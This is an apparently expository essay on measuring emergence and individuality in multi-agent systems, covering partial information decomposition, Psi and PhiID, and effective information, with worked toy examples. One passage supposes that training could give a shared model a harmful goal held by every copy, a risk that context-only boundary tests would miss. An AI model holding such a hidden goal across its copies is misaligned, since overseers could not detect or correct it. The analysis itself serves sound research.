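Interventions are necessary when the components are exact copies of each other. Doubrovinski measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given one copy, a very short program produces the other, so no measure of their contents can tell them apart. An intervention can, because a disturbance to one copy need not reach the other.

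Doubrovinski proves that a score computed from a system's history alone is not always enough to tell whether changing one part would affect another. The proof uses two cellular automata that produce exactly the same history, in which two copies of a pattern sit some distance apart. Changing the first copy never affects the second in one automaton, but in the other, part of the change reaches the second copy later. Because the histories are identical, any such score must be the same for both.

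Recording which disturbances have an effect is also not enough. The automata in a second pair share the same history and the same record of what affects what, but one carries disturbances forward intact while the other reduces them to one bit per cell. Doubrovinski therefore counts two lines of descent as one individual only if disturbances to one can be almost fully reconstructed from the other, directly or through intermediate lines.

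Many teams of AI agents consist of copies of one model. Given the same inputs, two copies could score an NTIC of 0.531 bits, like the copying pair, without any contact. An experimenter can test for a connection by changing one copy's private context, for example by telling it that a file has been deleted, and checking whether the other copy's behaviour changes by more than it does between ordinary reruns. Copies may also diverge, as the *Tetrahymena* cells did: those in each community descended from one founder and were genetically identical, but they moved differently.

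The answer also depends on what the experimenter can change. Doubrovinski treats the set of possible interventions as given, because information alone doesn't determine it. When several copies of a model are running, editing one copy's context may leave the others unchanged, which suggests that they are separate agents, but retraining the shared model changes all of them at once. If training gave the model a harmful goal, every copy could have that goal even though changing one copy's context never affected the others. A boundary test that edits only contexts would then count ten copies as ten unrelated agents.

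## Measuring synergy between agents

NTIC measures only the difference between redundancy and synergy. Partial information decomposition (PID) is an attempt to measure the two separately. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* as an alternative to interaction information, an older measure that also mixes redundancy with synergy and can therefore be negative.

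### Three equations for four unknowns

Suppose that a company releases a code change only if two reviewing agents both approve it. PID treats their votes, X₁ and X₂, as sources of information about a target Y, which is whether the release happens. It splits what the votes say about Y into four parts. Redundancy (Red) is information that each vote gives on its own, unique information (Unq₁ or Unq₂) comes from one vote but not the other, and synergy (Syn) comes only from both together. The parts must satisfy

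I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

An analyst can estimate the left-hand sides from a log, but three equations don't determine four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

Syn − Red = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)

so the log fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy. To go further, the analyst has to define one of the four parts, usually redundancy, and calculate the others from it. Any definition that adds 0.1 bits of redundancy also adds 0.1 bits of synergy.

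If no part may be negative, synergy is at least the difference above and at most the information both sources give together minus the information the better source gives alone. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) derive the matching limits for redundancy in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*.

In two standard test cases, the range shrinks to a single value. If Y is whether two independent coin flips differ (the XOR case), neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but both together determine it, so synergy is 1 bit. If both sources are copies of Y (the COPY case), the second adds no information to the first, so redundancy is 1 bit and synergy is zero.

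The release decision is a third test case, AND, because a change is released only if both reviewers approve it. Suppose each reviewer independently approves half of all changes. A release then has probability ¼, and the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If one reviewer rejects a change, it is not released, and if one approves it, the probability of release is ½. Knowing a single vote therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and provides 0.311 bits of information about the outcome. Synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.811 − 2 × 0.311 = 0.189 bits, but synergy itself can fall anywhere in a wide range, from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

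### Four ways to complete the decomposition

The simplest choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets redundancy to whatever the less informative source gives:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

For the release decision, MMI gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuity and Additivity Properties of Information Decompositions* that no valid decomposition of this kind can have more redundancy than MMI. It follows that none can have more synergy either. If MMI gives zero synergy, so do the other definitions, but a positive value under MMI may be zero under another definition.

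Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, takes the minimum separately for each value of the target:

I_min = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y;X₁), I(Y=y;X₂)}

Here I(Y=y;X₁) is the average amount by which knowing X₁ reduces the surprise of the outcome y. One of their examples is equivalent to finding a bug that is equally likely to be in file A, B or C. One agent reports only whether it is in A, and another only whether it is in B. Each report gives 0.918 bits. MMI counts all 0.918 bits as redundant, although the agents checked different files. I_min counts 0.585 bits as redundant, because either report always narrows three candidates to two or fewer. That leaves ⅓ of a bit of unique information for each agent and ⅓ of a bit of synergy, half as much synergy as under MMI. The two measures agree for the release decision.

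Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead. They argue that it should depend only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. Their measure, known as BROJA after the authors' initials, is

Unq₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂)

where Q can be any joint distribution that preserves the relation of X₁ to Y and the relation of X₂ to Y. In the release decision, both votes relate to the outcome in the same way, so one possible Q makes the reviewers always vote alike. The first vote then adds nothing to the second, unique information is zero, and synergy is again 0.5 bits.

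Synergistic disclosure, from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, defines synergy directly. Imagine an auditor who knows both votes and may publish any message V that reveals nothing about either vote taken alone. Synergy is the most that such a message can say about the target:

Syn = max over V of I(V;Y), with V independent of X₁ and of X₂

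When the votes are independent coin flips, the best message is whether they match. If they don't match, there was no release. If they do, the probability of a release is one half. The message therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the release and carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The other 0.5 bits count toward the part that corresponds to redundancy.

Under disclosure, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.189 bits, although the equations above require synergy to exceed redundancy. The four parts still add up to the total, but the parts belonging to one source need not add up to the information that source provides. Rosas and colleagues say readers have to interpret these parts differently from those of other decompositions.

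The choice of definition often makes little difference. On randomly generated distributions, Rosas and colleagues found correlations above 0.94 between the synergy values of BROJA, I_min and two other measures, and of about 0.70 between those and disclosure. But the joint distribution of two agents with separate memories is not randomly generated, and there the definition can determine whether any synergy is found.

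### Synergy in the toy pairs

For the toy pairs, the PID sources are both agents' current bits, and the target is both next bits, kept separate. Riedl and Rosas describe an emergence test that applies PID this way to every pair of agents in a group and takes the median synergy.

| Pair | Synergy minus redundancy | Synergy, MMI or I_min | Synergy, BROJA | Synergy, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
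| Parity | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copying | −0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.320 |

All the definitions agree about the parity and copying pairs. They disagree about the independent pair, whose agents are unrelated.

The error under MMI arises because MMI compares amounts of information without comparing their content. Each agent's bit gives 0.531 bits about the next state, so MMI treats those 0.531 bits as shared, even though each agent's bit is informative only about that agent's own future. Counting the shared information once accounts for only 0.531 of the 1.062 bits that the pair gives, and the equations assign the other 0.531 bits to synergy. I_min has the same problem because, for every possible next state, each agent's bit gives the same 0.531 bits.

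*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticized I_min on similar grounds soon after its introduction, arguing that I_min doesn't fully capture redundancy. In the standard counterexample, the target is a list of two independent coin flips, and I_min assigns the flips 1 bit of shared information about the target.

BROJA avoids the error because it is additive. When a system consists of two unrelated subsystems, its redundancy, unique information and synergy are each the sum of the subsystems' values. Each agent in the independent pair is a subsystem with 0.531 bits of unique information and no redundancy or synergy, so the pair has no redundancy or synergy either. Of the decompositions that Rauh and colleagues compared in detail, only BROJA is additive.

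Checking an MMI result against I_min would not reveal the mistake. The number-guessing experiment used these two measures, but it also compared its scores with null models, which can reveal the mistake if they preserve each agent's own persistence.

Disclosure gives 0.320 bits because an auditor can say whether the independent agents' bits match now, which helps predict whether they will match next time. The effect grows with the number of agents. If ten unrelated agents each repeated a random bit forever, disclosure would count 9 of the 10 bits they carry about their future as synergy. Rosas and colleagues interpret such values as a capacity, the most synergy the sources could have about any target. Under this interpretation, a high value doesn't show that the agents interact.

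BROJA can also give positive synergy for independent agents. If the target is only whether the agents' next bits match, each current bit alone gives no information about it, but both together give 0.320 bits, so every definition gives 0.320 bits of synergy. The synergy is real, but it comes from the analyst's decision to combine two unrelated bits into one target.

For numerical data such as agents' guesses, *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) derives exact formulas for normally distributed variables:

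Unq₁ = ½ Σ [log₂ λᵢ]₊ and Unq₂ = ½ Σ [−log₂ λᵢ]₊

The plus sign means that negative terms count as zero. Each λᵢ compares the variance that the two sources leave unexplained in one direction of the target, and it exceeds 1 where the first source leaves less. A single-number target has only one direction, so at most one source can have unique information, and the result equals MMI. If the target is both agents' next guesses, each agent can have unique information, and MMI may again yield synergy between unrelated agents.

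### Larger groups

With three agents, some information may be available either from agent 1 alone or from agents 2 and 3 together, and PID needs a separate part for it. As Matthias and colleagues note, n sources supply 2ⁿ − 1 equations, while the number of parts is two less than the nth Dedekind number, which comes from a sequence in combinatorics that grows extremely fast:

| Agents | Equations | Parts |
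|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. Researchers often analyze all pairs or triplets instead and combine the scores. Ten agents form only 45 pairs and 120 triplets, but this method misses patterns that involve more agents than it examines together. For example, if three agents each hold one bit and together preserve the parity of the three bits, every pair looks like noise.

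Another option is to calculate fewer parts. Rosas and colleagues propose a "backbone" with only n terms for n agents, which sorts information by how many agents' posts an auditor would have to compromise to reveal it. In their simulations of interacting magnetic spins, they varied the number of spins in each interaction, and only one term was above zero for each number. However, calculating each term still involves every joint state of the agents, and ten agents with ten possible actions each have ten billion joint states.

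The O-information gives a single number and requires no definition of redundancy. For n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σ [H(Xⱼ) − H(all variables except Xⱼ)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Across the four bits of a toy pair (two at the current step and two at the next), Ω is −1.062 for the parity pair, +1.062 for the copying pair and zero for the independent pair.

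These signs are correct, with no false positive, but the O-information has the same weakness as NTIC. Suppose three agents each post two bits. The first bits follow the XOR rule, so the third agent's bit shows whether the other two differ, which contributes −1 bit. The second bits are all identical, which contributes +1 bit. The O-information is therefore zero, as it would be for three independent agents. Riedl and Rosas advise also reporting the total strength of dependence, which would distinguish these two cases.

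### The inconsistency theorems

One might hope that somebody will eventually find a definition without such defects. Matthias and colleagues prove that this is impossible for three properties that ordinary mutual information has:

- **Non-negativity:** no part is below zero.
- **The chain rule:** redundancy about a two-component target equals redundancy about one component plus redundancy about the other once the first is known.
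- **Re-encoding invariance:** the result stays the same if someone renames the target's values or lists its components in another order.

No decomposition has all three, even with two sources. The proof uses two agents that flip separate coins, and a target that consists of the first agent's flip and whether the flips match. The redundancy is calculated for one part of the target, then for the other part once the first is known, and the total depends on the order. If the calculation starts with the first agent's flip, the total is zero, because the second agent has no information about that flip and, once it is known, the first agent has no further information about the match. If it starts with the match, the total is 1 bit, because neither agent alone has any information about the match but, once it is known, each agent can work out the first agent's flip.

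I_min and BROJA do not satisfy the chain rule. A measure based on what both observers know does, but it can produce negative redundancy. Suppose that two observers each see one coin, the target is whether the coins match, and both coins show 0. Both observers know that at least one coin shows 0, which leaves three equally likely combinations, and the coins match in only one of them. Although the coins do match, this shared knowledge lowers the probability of a match from ½ to ⅓. The measure therefore gives a redundancy of log₂(⅔) ≈ −0.585 bits, which Matthias and colleagues interpret as misinformation.

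Another theorem matters more for teams because it concerns the false positive in the independent pair. Part of the fix for that error is to require that two independent sources share no information about a list of their own values. BROJA meets this requirement for two sources. With three or more, no decomposition can meet it while also being non-negative and invariant under re-encoding. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved an earlier version, and Matthias and colleagues reduced the assumptions and extended the proof to every larger number of sources.

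The conflict appears with three agents whose posts follow the XOR rule, when the target is all three posts. Any two posts are independent and determine the third, so the requirement implies that no two agents share any information about the target. Each agent gives 1 bit about the target, so without overlap the three would give 3 bits, but the whole target contains only 2.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) use the same example in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* to show that decompositions of subsystems may not fit together. If the analyst keeps the requirement and also makes the three-agent decomposition agree with those of the pairs, the parts add up to 3 bits, but the whole contains only 2.

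Adding only some of the parts doesn't solve this in general. Lyu and colleagues construct a second system in which each agent posts three bits and the target is three independent bits. For each target bit, one agent posts it and the other two can reconstruct it together. The parts have the same values as in the first system, but the total is 3 bits instead of 2, so no fixed rule for choosing which parts to add can give the correct total for both systems.

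Lyu and colleagues conclude that researchers need a different structure for decomposing information. They propose one for three-variable systems that uses a new summation rule. Matthias and colleagues object to changing the summation rules. They argue that if the parts of a source's information don't add up to the whole, at least one part can't be what its name suggests.

### Whether PID is a good foundation

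These results make a strong case against basing claims of emergence on PID. Riedl and Rosas say that PID gives such claims a "precise, falsifiable criterion", namely that the system must carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. But a log determines only the difference between synergy and redundancy, and the amount of each depends on a convention. For the independent pair, that convention decides whether there is any synergy, and the repair that works for two agents can't extend to three without giving up something else. The difference itself needs only mutual information and gave no false positive in the table above, so a critic could reasonably say that the decomposition introduced the error in this case.

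Matthias and colleagues think abandoning PID is understandable but premature. They argue that there can be good reasons to give up a property such as the chain rule, and point to neural networks that learn successfully when each neuron is trained on a PID objective.

Riedl and Rosas reply that they don't want to replace simpler measures. In their view, PID supplies the vocabulary to say what those measures capture. For example, an O-information of zero may mean either that the agents are unrelated or that strong redundancy and strong synergy cancel, which can't be explained without separate concepts of the two. Riedl and Rosas also accept that no definition is best for every purpose, and ask researchers to choose one that suits the data and the problem.

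Riedl and Rosas apply this vocabulary to an experiment by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and with an AI model. People improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that the model's own information about the outcome was close to zero on these questions, so there could be little redundancy or unique information from the model. If so, the improvement points to synergy whichever definition is used, as in the parity pair. The premise is doubtful, though, because a model that gets a question wrong may still supply a useful fact or rule out an option.

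The defence supports the vocabulary better than it supports any single number. An analyst can keep the vocabulary and avoid the convention by reporting the full range of synergy that the three equations allow. The only possible value is 0.531 bits for the parity pair and zero for the copying pair. For the independent pair, the range runs from zero to 0.531 bits, so the data don't require the positive score that MMI gives.

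## Testing whether the group predicts its own future better than its members do

A synergy score shows that two agents' posts are informative together, but not which property of the group carries that information forward. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues turn synergy into a test of a specific group variable, such as a team's total or its error. The variable passes if it contains information about the system's future that no component holds alone.

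### What makes a group variable emergent

Let X be the state of all the components and V the group variable. The theory requires V to be *supervenient*, which means that someone who knows X at one moment learns nothing more about the system's future from V. The sum, average or parity of the current posts is supervenient, even if the analyst measures it with some noise, but a quantity that combines posts from several rounds generally isn't.

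This requirement seems to rule out emergence, because V can never add anything to the full state. The definition avoids the problem by comparing V with the components one at a time. V is causally emergent if

Un(V now; X later | X now) > 0

Here Un is unique information from partial information decomposition (PID), with V added as a source alongside the components. In the parity pair, the two bits together determine the parity, yet the parity gives 0.531 bits of information about the future while neither bit alone gives any.

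Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has at least one emergent variable if and only if its components have synergy about their joint future. The amount of synergy also caps how emergent any variable can be. An analyst could therefore rule out emergence without proposing a group variable, but the answer depends on how synergy is defined. For example, the independent pair has positive synergy under MMI and disclosure but zero under BROJA.

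### The practical criterion and its companions

Calculating unique information requires the joint statistics of every component, which a log of ten agents rarely supplies. The practical criterion Ψ needs only two variables at a time:

Ψ(V) = I(V now; V later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

The first term measures how well the group variable predicts its own future, and the second adds up how well each component predicts that same future. A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, so a negative value is inconclusive. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in their survey of the field, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, that the analyst has to supply the group variable in advance.

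The proof that a positive Ψ implies synergy has three steps. First, V can't predict its own future better than all the components together do. Second, the information the components give together about V's future, minus the sum of what each gives separately, can't exceed their synergy about V's future. Third, that synergy can't exceed their synergy about the whole system's future, because the whole system's future determines V's future.

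The last step is an assumption about the decomposition, and BROJA violates it. For the independent pair, BROJA gives 0.320 bits of synergy about the next parity but none about the two next bits, although the bits determine the parity. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover BROJA, the only definition in the earlier comparison that gave these unrelated agents zero synergy.

Two companion quantities describe what an emergent variable predicts:

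Δ(V) = maxⱼ [ I(V now; Xⱼ later) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ now; Xⱼ later) ]

Γ(V) = maxⱼ I(V now; Xⱼ later)

If Δ is positive, there is *downward causation*, meaning the group variable predicts something about one component's future that no single component predicts. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, there is *causal decoupling*, meaning the group variable predicts its own future but not that of any individual component. Rosas and colleagues compare such a variable to a "statistical ghost". When the data come from a log, "causation" and "causal" in these terms refer to prediction.

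All three quantities have stricter versions that compare V with every group of k components. Suppose four agents form two unrelated parity pairs, and V is the parity of the first pair. Ψ is 0.531 when V is compared with single agents but zero when it is compared with pairs, because the first pair accounts for all of V's predictability. Raising k can show that an apparent property of a team of four belongs to two of its members, but it requires more data and makes a positive score harder to reach.

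### The toy pairs

For the independent pair with the sum as group variable, the earlier calculation gave a self-prediction of 0.691 bits. Now suppose we know only that the first agent posted 1. It will post 1 again with probability 0.9, and the other agent is equally likely to post either bit, so the next sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45. That leaves 1.234 bits of the sum's original 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so one agent's bit gives 0.266 bits. Together the two agents contribute 0.531, and

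Ψ = 0.691 − 0.531 = 0.160 bits

The table includes the comparing pair, in which the second agent flips coins and the first reports whether the two previous posts differed.

| Pair and group variable | V about its own future | Agents about V's future, added up | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity pair, parity | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying pair, shared bit | 0.531 | 1.062 | −0.531 | −0.531 | 0.531 |
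| Independent pair, sum | 0.691 | 0.531 | 0.160 | −0.266 | 0.266 |
| Independent pair, parity | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 | −0.531 | 0 |
| Independent pair, both bits kept apart | 1.062 | 1.062 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Comparing pair, parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The parity pair gives the desired result, including causal decoupling. The comparing pair shows why Δ is useful. Its current parity does not help predict its next parity, so Ψ is zero, but it determines the first agent's next post.

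The copying pair has the lowest Ψ in the table, although its members always act alike. Each agent's bit gives the same 0.531 bits of information about the shared bit's future, and Ψ subtracts this amount once for each agent. With ten copies, Ψ would subtract it ten times, and the score would be 0.531 − 5.310 = −4.779 bits. In general, Ψ counts a piece of information once in the first term and subtracts it once for every agent that has it. Information that three agents share therefore has a net weight of −2, so a group with real synergy can still score below zero if its members also share a lot of information.

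The independent pair has the opposite problem. Its positive scores, like its synergy about the next parity, arise because the analyst combines two unrelated bits into one variable. If the analyst keeps the bits apart, the score is zero. When parity is the group variable, these unrelated agents even pass the test for causal decoupling.

The same problem occurs in larger groups. Suppose ten agents each post a normally distributed number with the same variance, each agent's successive numbers have a correlation of 0.8, and no agent influences another. If the group variable is their total, the current total provides −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) = 0.737 bits of information about the next total. Each agent's current number provides −½ log₂(1 − 0.064) = 0.048 bits about the next total, or 0.477 summed over all ten, so Ψ is 0.260. Ψ is positive for any group of two or more such agents whose successive numbers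 have a nonzero correlation. A raw Ψ above zero is therefore weak evidence of a group, and an analyst has to compare it with a null model that keeps each agent's persistence but removes the links between agents.

A group variable that isn't supervenient can also have a positive Ψ for trivial reasons. Rosas and colleagues note that this happens with any time series that predicts itself but has no connection to the system. For example, someone studying a team of support agents might choose the number of waiting customers as the group variable. If customers arrive in long busy spells unrelated to the agents, the number waiting now could predict the number waiting later even though no agent's actions do, and Ψ would be positive.

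### Tracing information from past to future

The distinction between downward causation and causal decoupling comes from integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) set out in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. PID sorts information by which components hold it now. ΦID also sorts it by which components will hold it later. With two agents there are four categories at each end (redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second, and synergistic), which makes 16 combinations. Mediano and colleagues group these into six modes:

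- **Storage:** information stays in the same category, such as a fact that only one agent knows and continues to be the only one to know.
- **Copy:** information that one agent had becomes available from both.
- **Transfer:** information moves from one agent to the other.
- **Erasure:** information that both had remains with only one.
- **Downward causation:** information that was synergistic becomes available from individual agents.
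- **Upward causation:** information that individual agents had becomes synergistic.

The parity pair has one non-zero entry, 0.531 bits that are synergistic both now and later. ΦID classifies this as storage, and Rosas and colleagues also call it causal decoupling. The copying pair's 0.531 bits are redundant at both times.

This accounting can separate systems that a single score treats as equal. One such score is whole-minus-sum integrated information:

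Φ = I(X now; X later) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ now; Xⱼ later)

Mediano and colleagues compare three systems of two bits. In the first, the second bit copies the first bit's previous value. In the second, the first bit becomes the parity of the two bits' previous values. The third keeps its parity and is otherwise random. Φ is 1 bit for all three, but ΦID shows that it comes from transfer in the first system, downward causation in the second and stored synergy in the third.

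It also shows that transfer entropy, a common measure of who influences whom, mixes several modes. In recordings from 40 healthy people watching Disney's *Fantasia*, transfer entropy was higher from breathing to heart rate than in the other direction. The difference came mainly from synergy between the two signals, while genuine transfer didn't differ significantly between directions. Likewise, high transfer entropy between two AI agents doesn't prove that one passed on information that only it had.

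Like PID, ΦID has too few equations. Mutual information and PID supply 15 equations for its 16 unknowns, so the analyst must also define "double redundancy", the information that both agents have now and both will have later. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the theory, mainly uses an extension of MMI that sets double redundancy to the smallest mutual information between any one agent's present and any one agent's future.

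This choice gives nonsensical results for the independent pair. The natural answer is that each agent stores 0.531 bits of its own, but the MMI version assigns 1.062 bits to stored synergy and offsets the excess with negative entries elsewhere. Downward causation totals −0.531 bits, although Rosas and colleagues' theory requires it to be at least zero.

*Decomposing past and future* builds another definition from the possibilities that an observation rules out. Mediano and colleagues advise checking that a result holds under more than one definition. *DIPHINE* (2026) offers a neural-network estimator for the 16 parts.

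Φ, a by-product of ΦID, does better on the toy pairs than Ψ. It is 0.531 for the parity pair, −0.531 for the copying pair and zero for the independent pair. It avoids the false positive because it measures how well each agent predicts its own future, with no group variable that mixes the two agents. Mediano and colleagues also propose a revised Φ that adds back the double redundancy. Under MMI this changes only the copying pair's score, which rises to zero. But the revised score also includes transfer, so a positive value may mean only that one agent copies another. It also can't distinguish the copying pair from the independent pair, since both score zero.

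### Cells, flocks and a monkey's wrist

Rosas and colleagues tested the practical criterion on three systems. The first was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules and can form moving patterns called particles. In each of 50,000 runs, they placed up to two particles on a 15-by-15 grid, varying their types and positions, and recorded the result after 1,000 steps. The group variable was which types of particle were present, regardless of position.

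The particle types at the start carried 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. Ψ was 0.58, so the information from the 225 individual cells added up to about 0.41 bits. Γ was only 0.009, which suggests that the particles are close to causally decoupled from individual cells. The choice of variable probably contributed to these results, because a particle could start almost anywhere, so any single fixed cell carries little information about its type.

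The second test used a flock of ten simulated birds, or "boids". Each boid steers towards the centre of the flock, aligns itself with its neighbours and avoids the nearest one. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance and used the flock's centre of mass as the group variable, averaging Ψ over 25 runs of 5,000 steps. Ψ was positive at intermediate avoidance, where flocks form and break up. With very strong avoidance, the boids scattered and the centre's movement became hard to predict from its own past. With no avoidance, they circled in a tight formation. The centre's past then predicted its future well, but the boids' separate contributions added up to more than that, so the tight flock failed the test for the same reason as the copying pair.

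For the third test, they used recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for objects. They trained a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the electrodes and used its output as the group variable. The wrist's actual position wouldn't have been valid, since the electrodes miss much of the brain activity that affects it. Over 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049, and Ψ stayed positive for delays of up to about 0.2 seconds.

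A decoder that combines 64 persistent signals could score above zero for the same reason as the total of ten unrelated agents. Rosas and colleagues tested for a related artefact by shuffling the wrist positions in time, retraining the decoder on the shuffled positions and computing Ψ again. The score was significantly lower, so the original decoder had captured something that an arbitrary combination of the same signals would not. This difference is better evidence than the original score of 1.275.

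### Correcting Ψ for large groups

The repeated subtraction of shared information gets worse as groups grow. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add it back in stages. Information that all n agents share appears n times in the sum that Ψ subtracts, which is n − 1 times too many. The first correction is therefore

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(all agents; V later)

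The second correction does the same for information that groups of n − 1 agents share. Since each of those groups also shares whatever all n agents share, it then has to remove the overlap:

Ψ₂ = Ψ + (n − 2) × Σᵢ Red(all agents but i; V later) + [n − 1 − n(n − 2)] × Red(all agents; V later)

Further corrections extend down to pairs of agents. Each stage requires more redundancy terms, so the analyst can save computing time by stopping early and accepting a less accurate result. The corrected measure also loses one advantage of the original Ψ, which needed no definition of redundancy.

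Sas and colleagues use MMI, under which the redundancy of a group is whatever its least informative member gives. The full series of corrections then simplifies to

I(V now; V later) − maxⱼ I(Xⱼ now; V later)

In other words, the fully corrected score is how much better the group variable predicts its own future than the best single agent does.

With two agents, the first correction is the same as the full correction. It raises the copying pair from −0.531 to zero and leaves the parity pair at 0.531. It also raises the independent pair with the sum as group variable from 0.160 to 0.425, because MMI treats the two agents' separate contributions to the sum as shared information. For the ten unrelated agents with normally distributed numbers, the first correction raises the score from 0.260 to 0.689. The first correction makes the test more sensitive to real groups but also makes the false positives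 larger.

Sas and colleagues repeated the flock simulation with 20 runs at each of three levels of avoidance. They then analysed recordings of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank at 20 frames a second. The group variable was again the centre of mass.

| Group | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, intermediate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.777 |
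| Boids, high avoidance | 0.335 | Almost unchanged |
| Schools of ayu | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction changed the conclusion about the two groups whose members move alike, the tightly circling flock and the fish. It had little effect on the scattered boids, which share little information. The fish still showed no downward causation, as Δ rose only from −1.28 to −1.10.

In the boids, the full correction also changed the ranking. The tight flock now scored highest and the score fell as avoidance increased, whereas the original Ψ had peaked at intermediate avoidance. Sas and colleagues call this unexpected and want more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. The simplified formula suggests that the tight flock scores highest because its centre of mass is very predictable from its own past and the score no longer subtracts the same information ten times.

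The change matters because researchers have often associated emergence with a balance between order and disorder, and the original flock result appeared to support this view. If the repeated subtraction produced the peak, the peak reflects how Ψ is calculated more than how flocks behave.

The corrected score of 0.98 for the fish shows that the school's centre predicts its own movement much better than a single fish does. Sas and colleagues take this as evidence of emergence, but they don't compare it with a null model, and the centre of ten unrelated fish with steady habits could also score above zero. An analyst could check this with the recordings by taking one fish from each of the six schools, computing the score for this artificial school, and seeing whether six fish that really swam together score higher.

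## Measuring causal emergence by intervention

Recordings of a fish school show whether its centre predicts its own movement, but not what would happen if someone moved the fish. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a rival measure of causal emergence that depends on interventions. It uses effective information (EI), as does the flexibility score for a system and its environment. The analyst computes EI for the most detailed description of a system and for coarse-grained descriptions. If a coarse-grained description has a higher EI than the most detailed one, the system counts as causally emergent.

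### Setting every state equally often

To find the EI of a system with n states, the experimenter puts it into each state equally often and records what follows:

EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state | do(s)) over all n states s

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with probability ⅓ each. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. If the experimenter sets all four states equally often, they are also equally common one step later, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Three times in four, the present state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and otherwise it leaves none:

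EI = 2 − ¾ × 1.585 = 0.811 bits

A coarse-grained description lumps states 1, 2 and 3 together as A and calls state 4 B. To set the system to A, the experimenter picks one of A's three states at random. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so setting A and B equally often gives an EI of 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits more than the four-state description gives.

EI can rise because it is the product of two factors:

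EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor. In the example, degeneracy is zero at both levels. Lumping lowers log₂ n from 2 to 1, but it raises determinism from 0.406 to 1, which more than makes up for the loss.

Coarse-graining can increase EI even in a system without noise. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six AND gates in which different states often have the same successor. Its EI is 2.43 bits at the micro scale and 3 bits after the best coarse-graining, which removes this degeneracy.

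Hoel compares coarse-graining to an error-correcting code. A sender who uses the four states as separate signals tries to send 2 bits per step, but the receiver can't tell the first three apart. The sender can send 1 bit per step without errors by using only A and B.

### Whether the weighting produces the gain

Setting A and B equally often is a different experiment from setting the four states equally often. It puts the system into states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and into state 4 with probability 1/2. With these weights, the next detailed state has an entropy of 1.792 bits, and knowing the present state leaves 0.792 bits of uncertainty on average. The detailed description therefore also gives 1 bit.

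| Weights on states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information in the detailed description | Information in the lumped description |
|---|---|---|
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, ½ | 1 | 1 |

The two descriptions score the same whenever they use the same weights. Hoel's gain comes only from comparing 0.811 in one row with 1 in the other, which uses different weights.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, calls this a "normalization issue". In his example, the first seven of eight states all lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. The detailed EI is 0.54 bits and the lumped EI is 1 bit. Aaronson argues that the lumped weights should follow from the detailed ones. Knowing the detailed state would then always give at least as much information about the future as knowing the lumped state, because the detailed state determines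 the lumped one.

Without that requirement, the gain depends on how finely the analyst describes the system. Suppose a team of AI agents has 999 ways to word "keep working", which follow one another at random, and one stop message that is always followed by itself. EI is 0.011 bits if the analyst treats each wording as a separate state, but 1 bit if the analyst treats all 999 as one message. Adding more synonyms would increase the apparent emergence without changing anything the team does.

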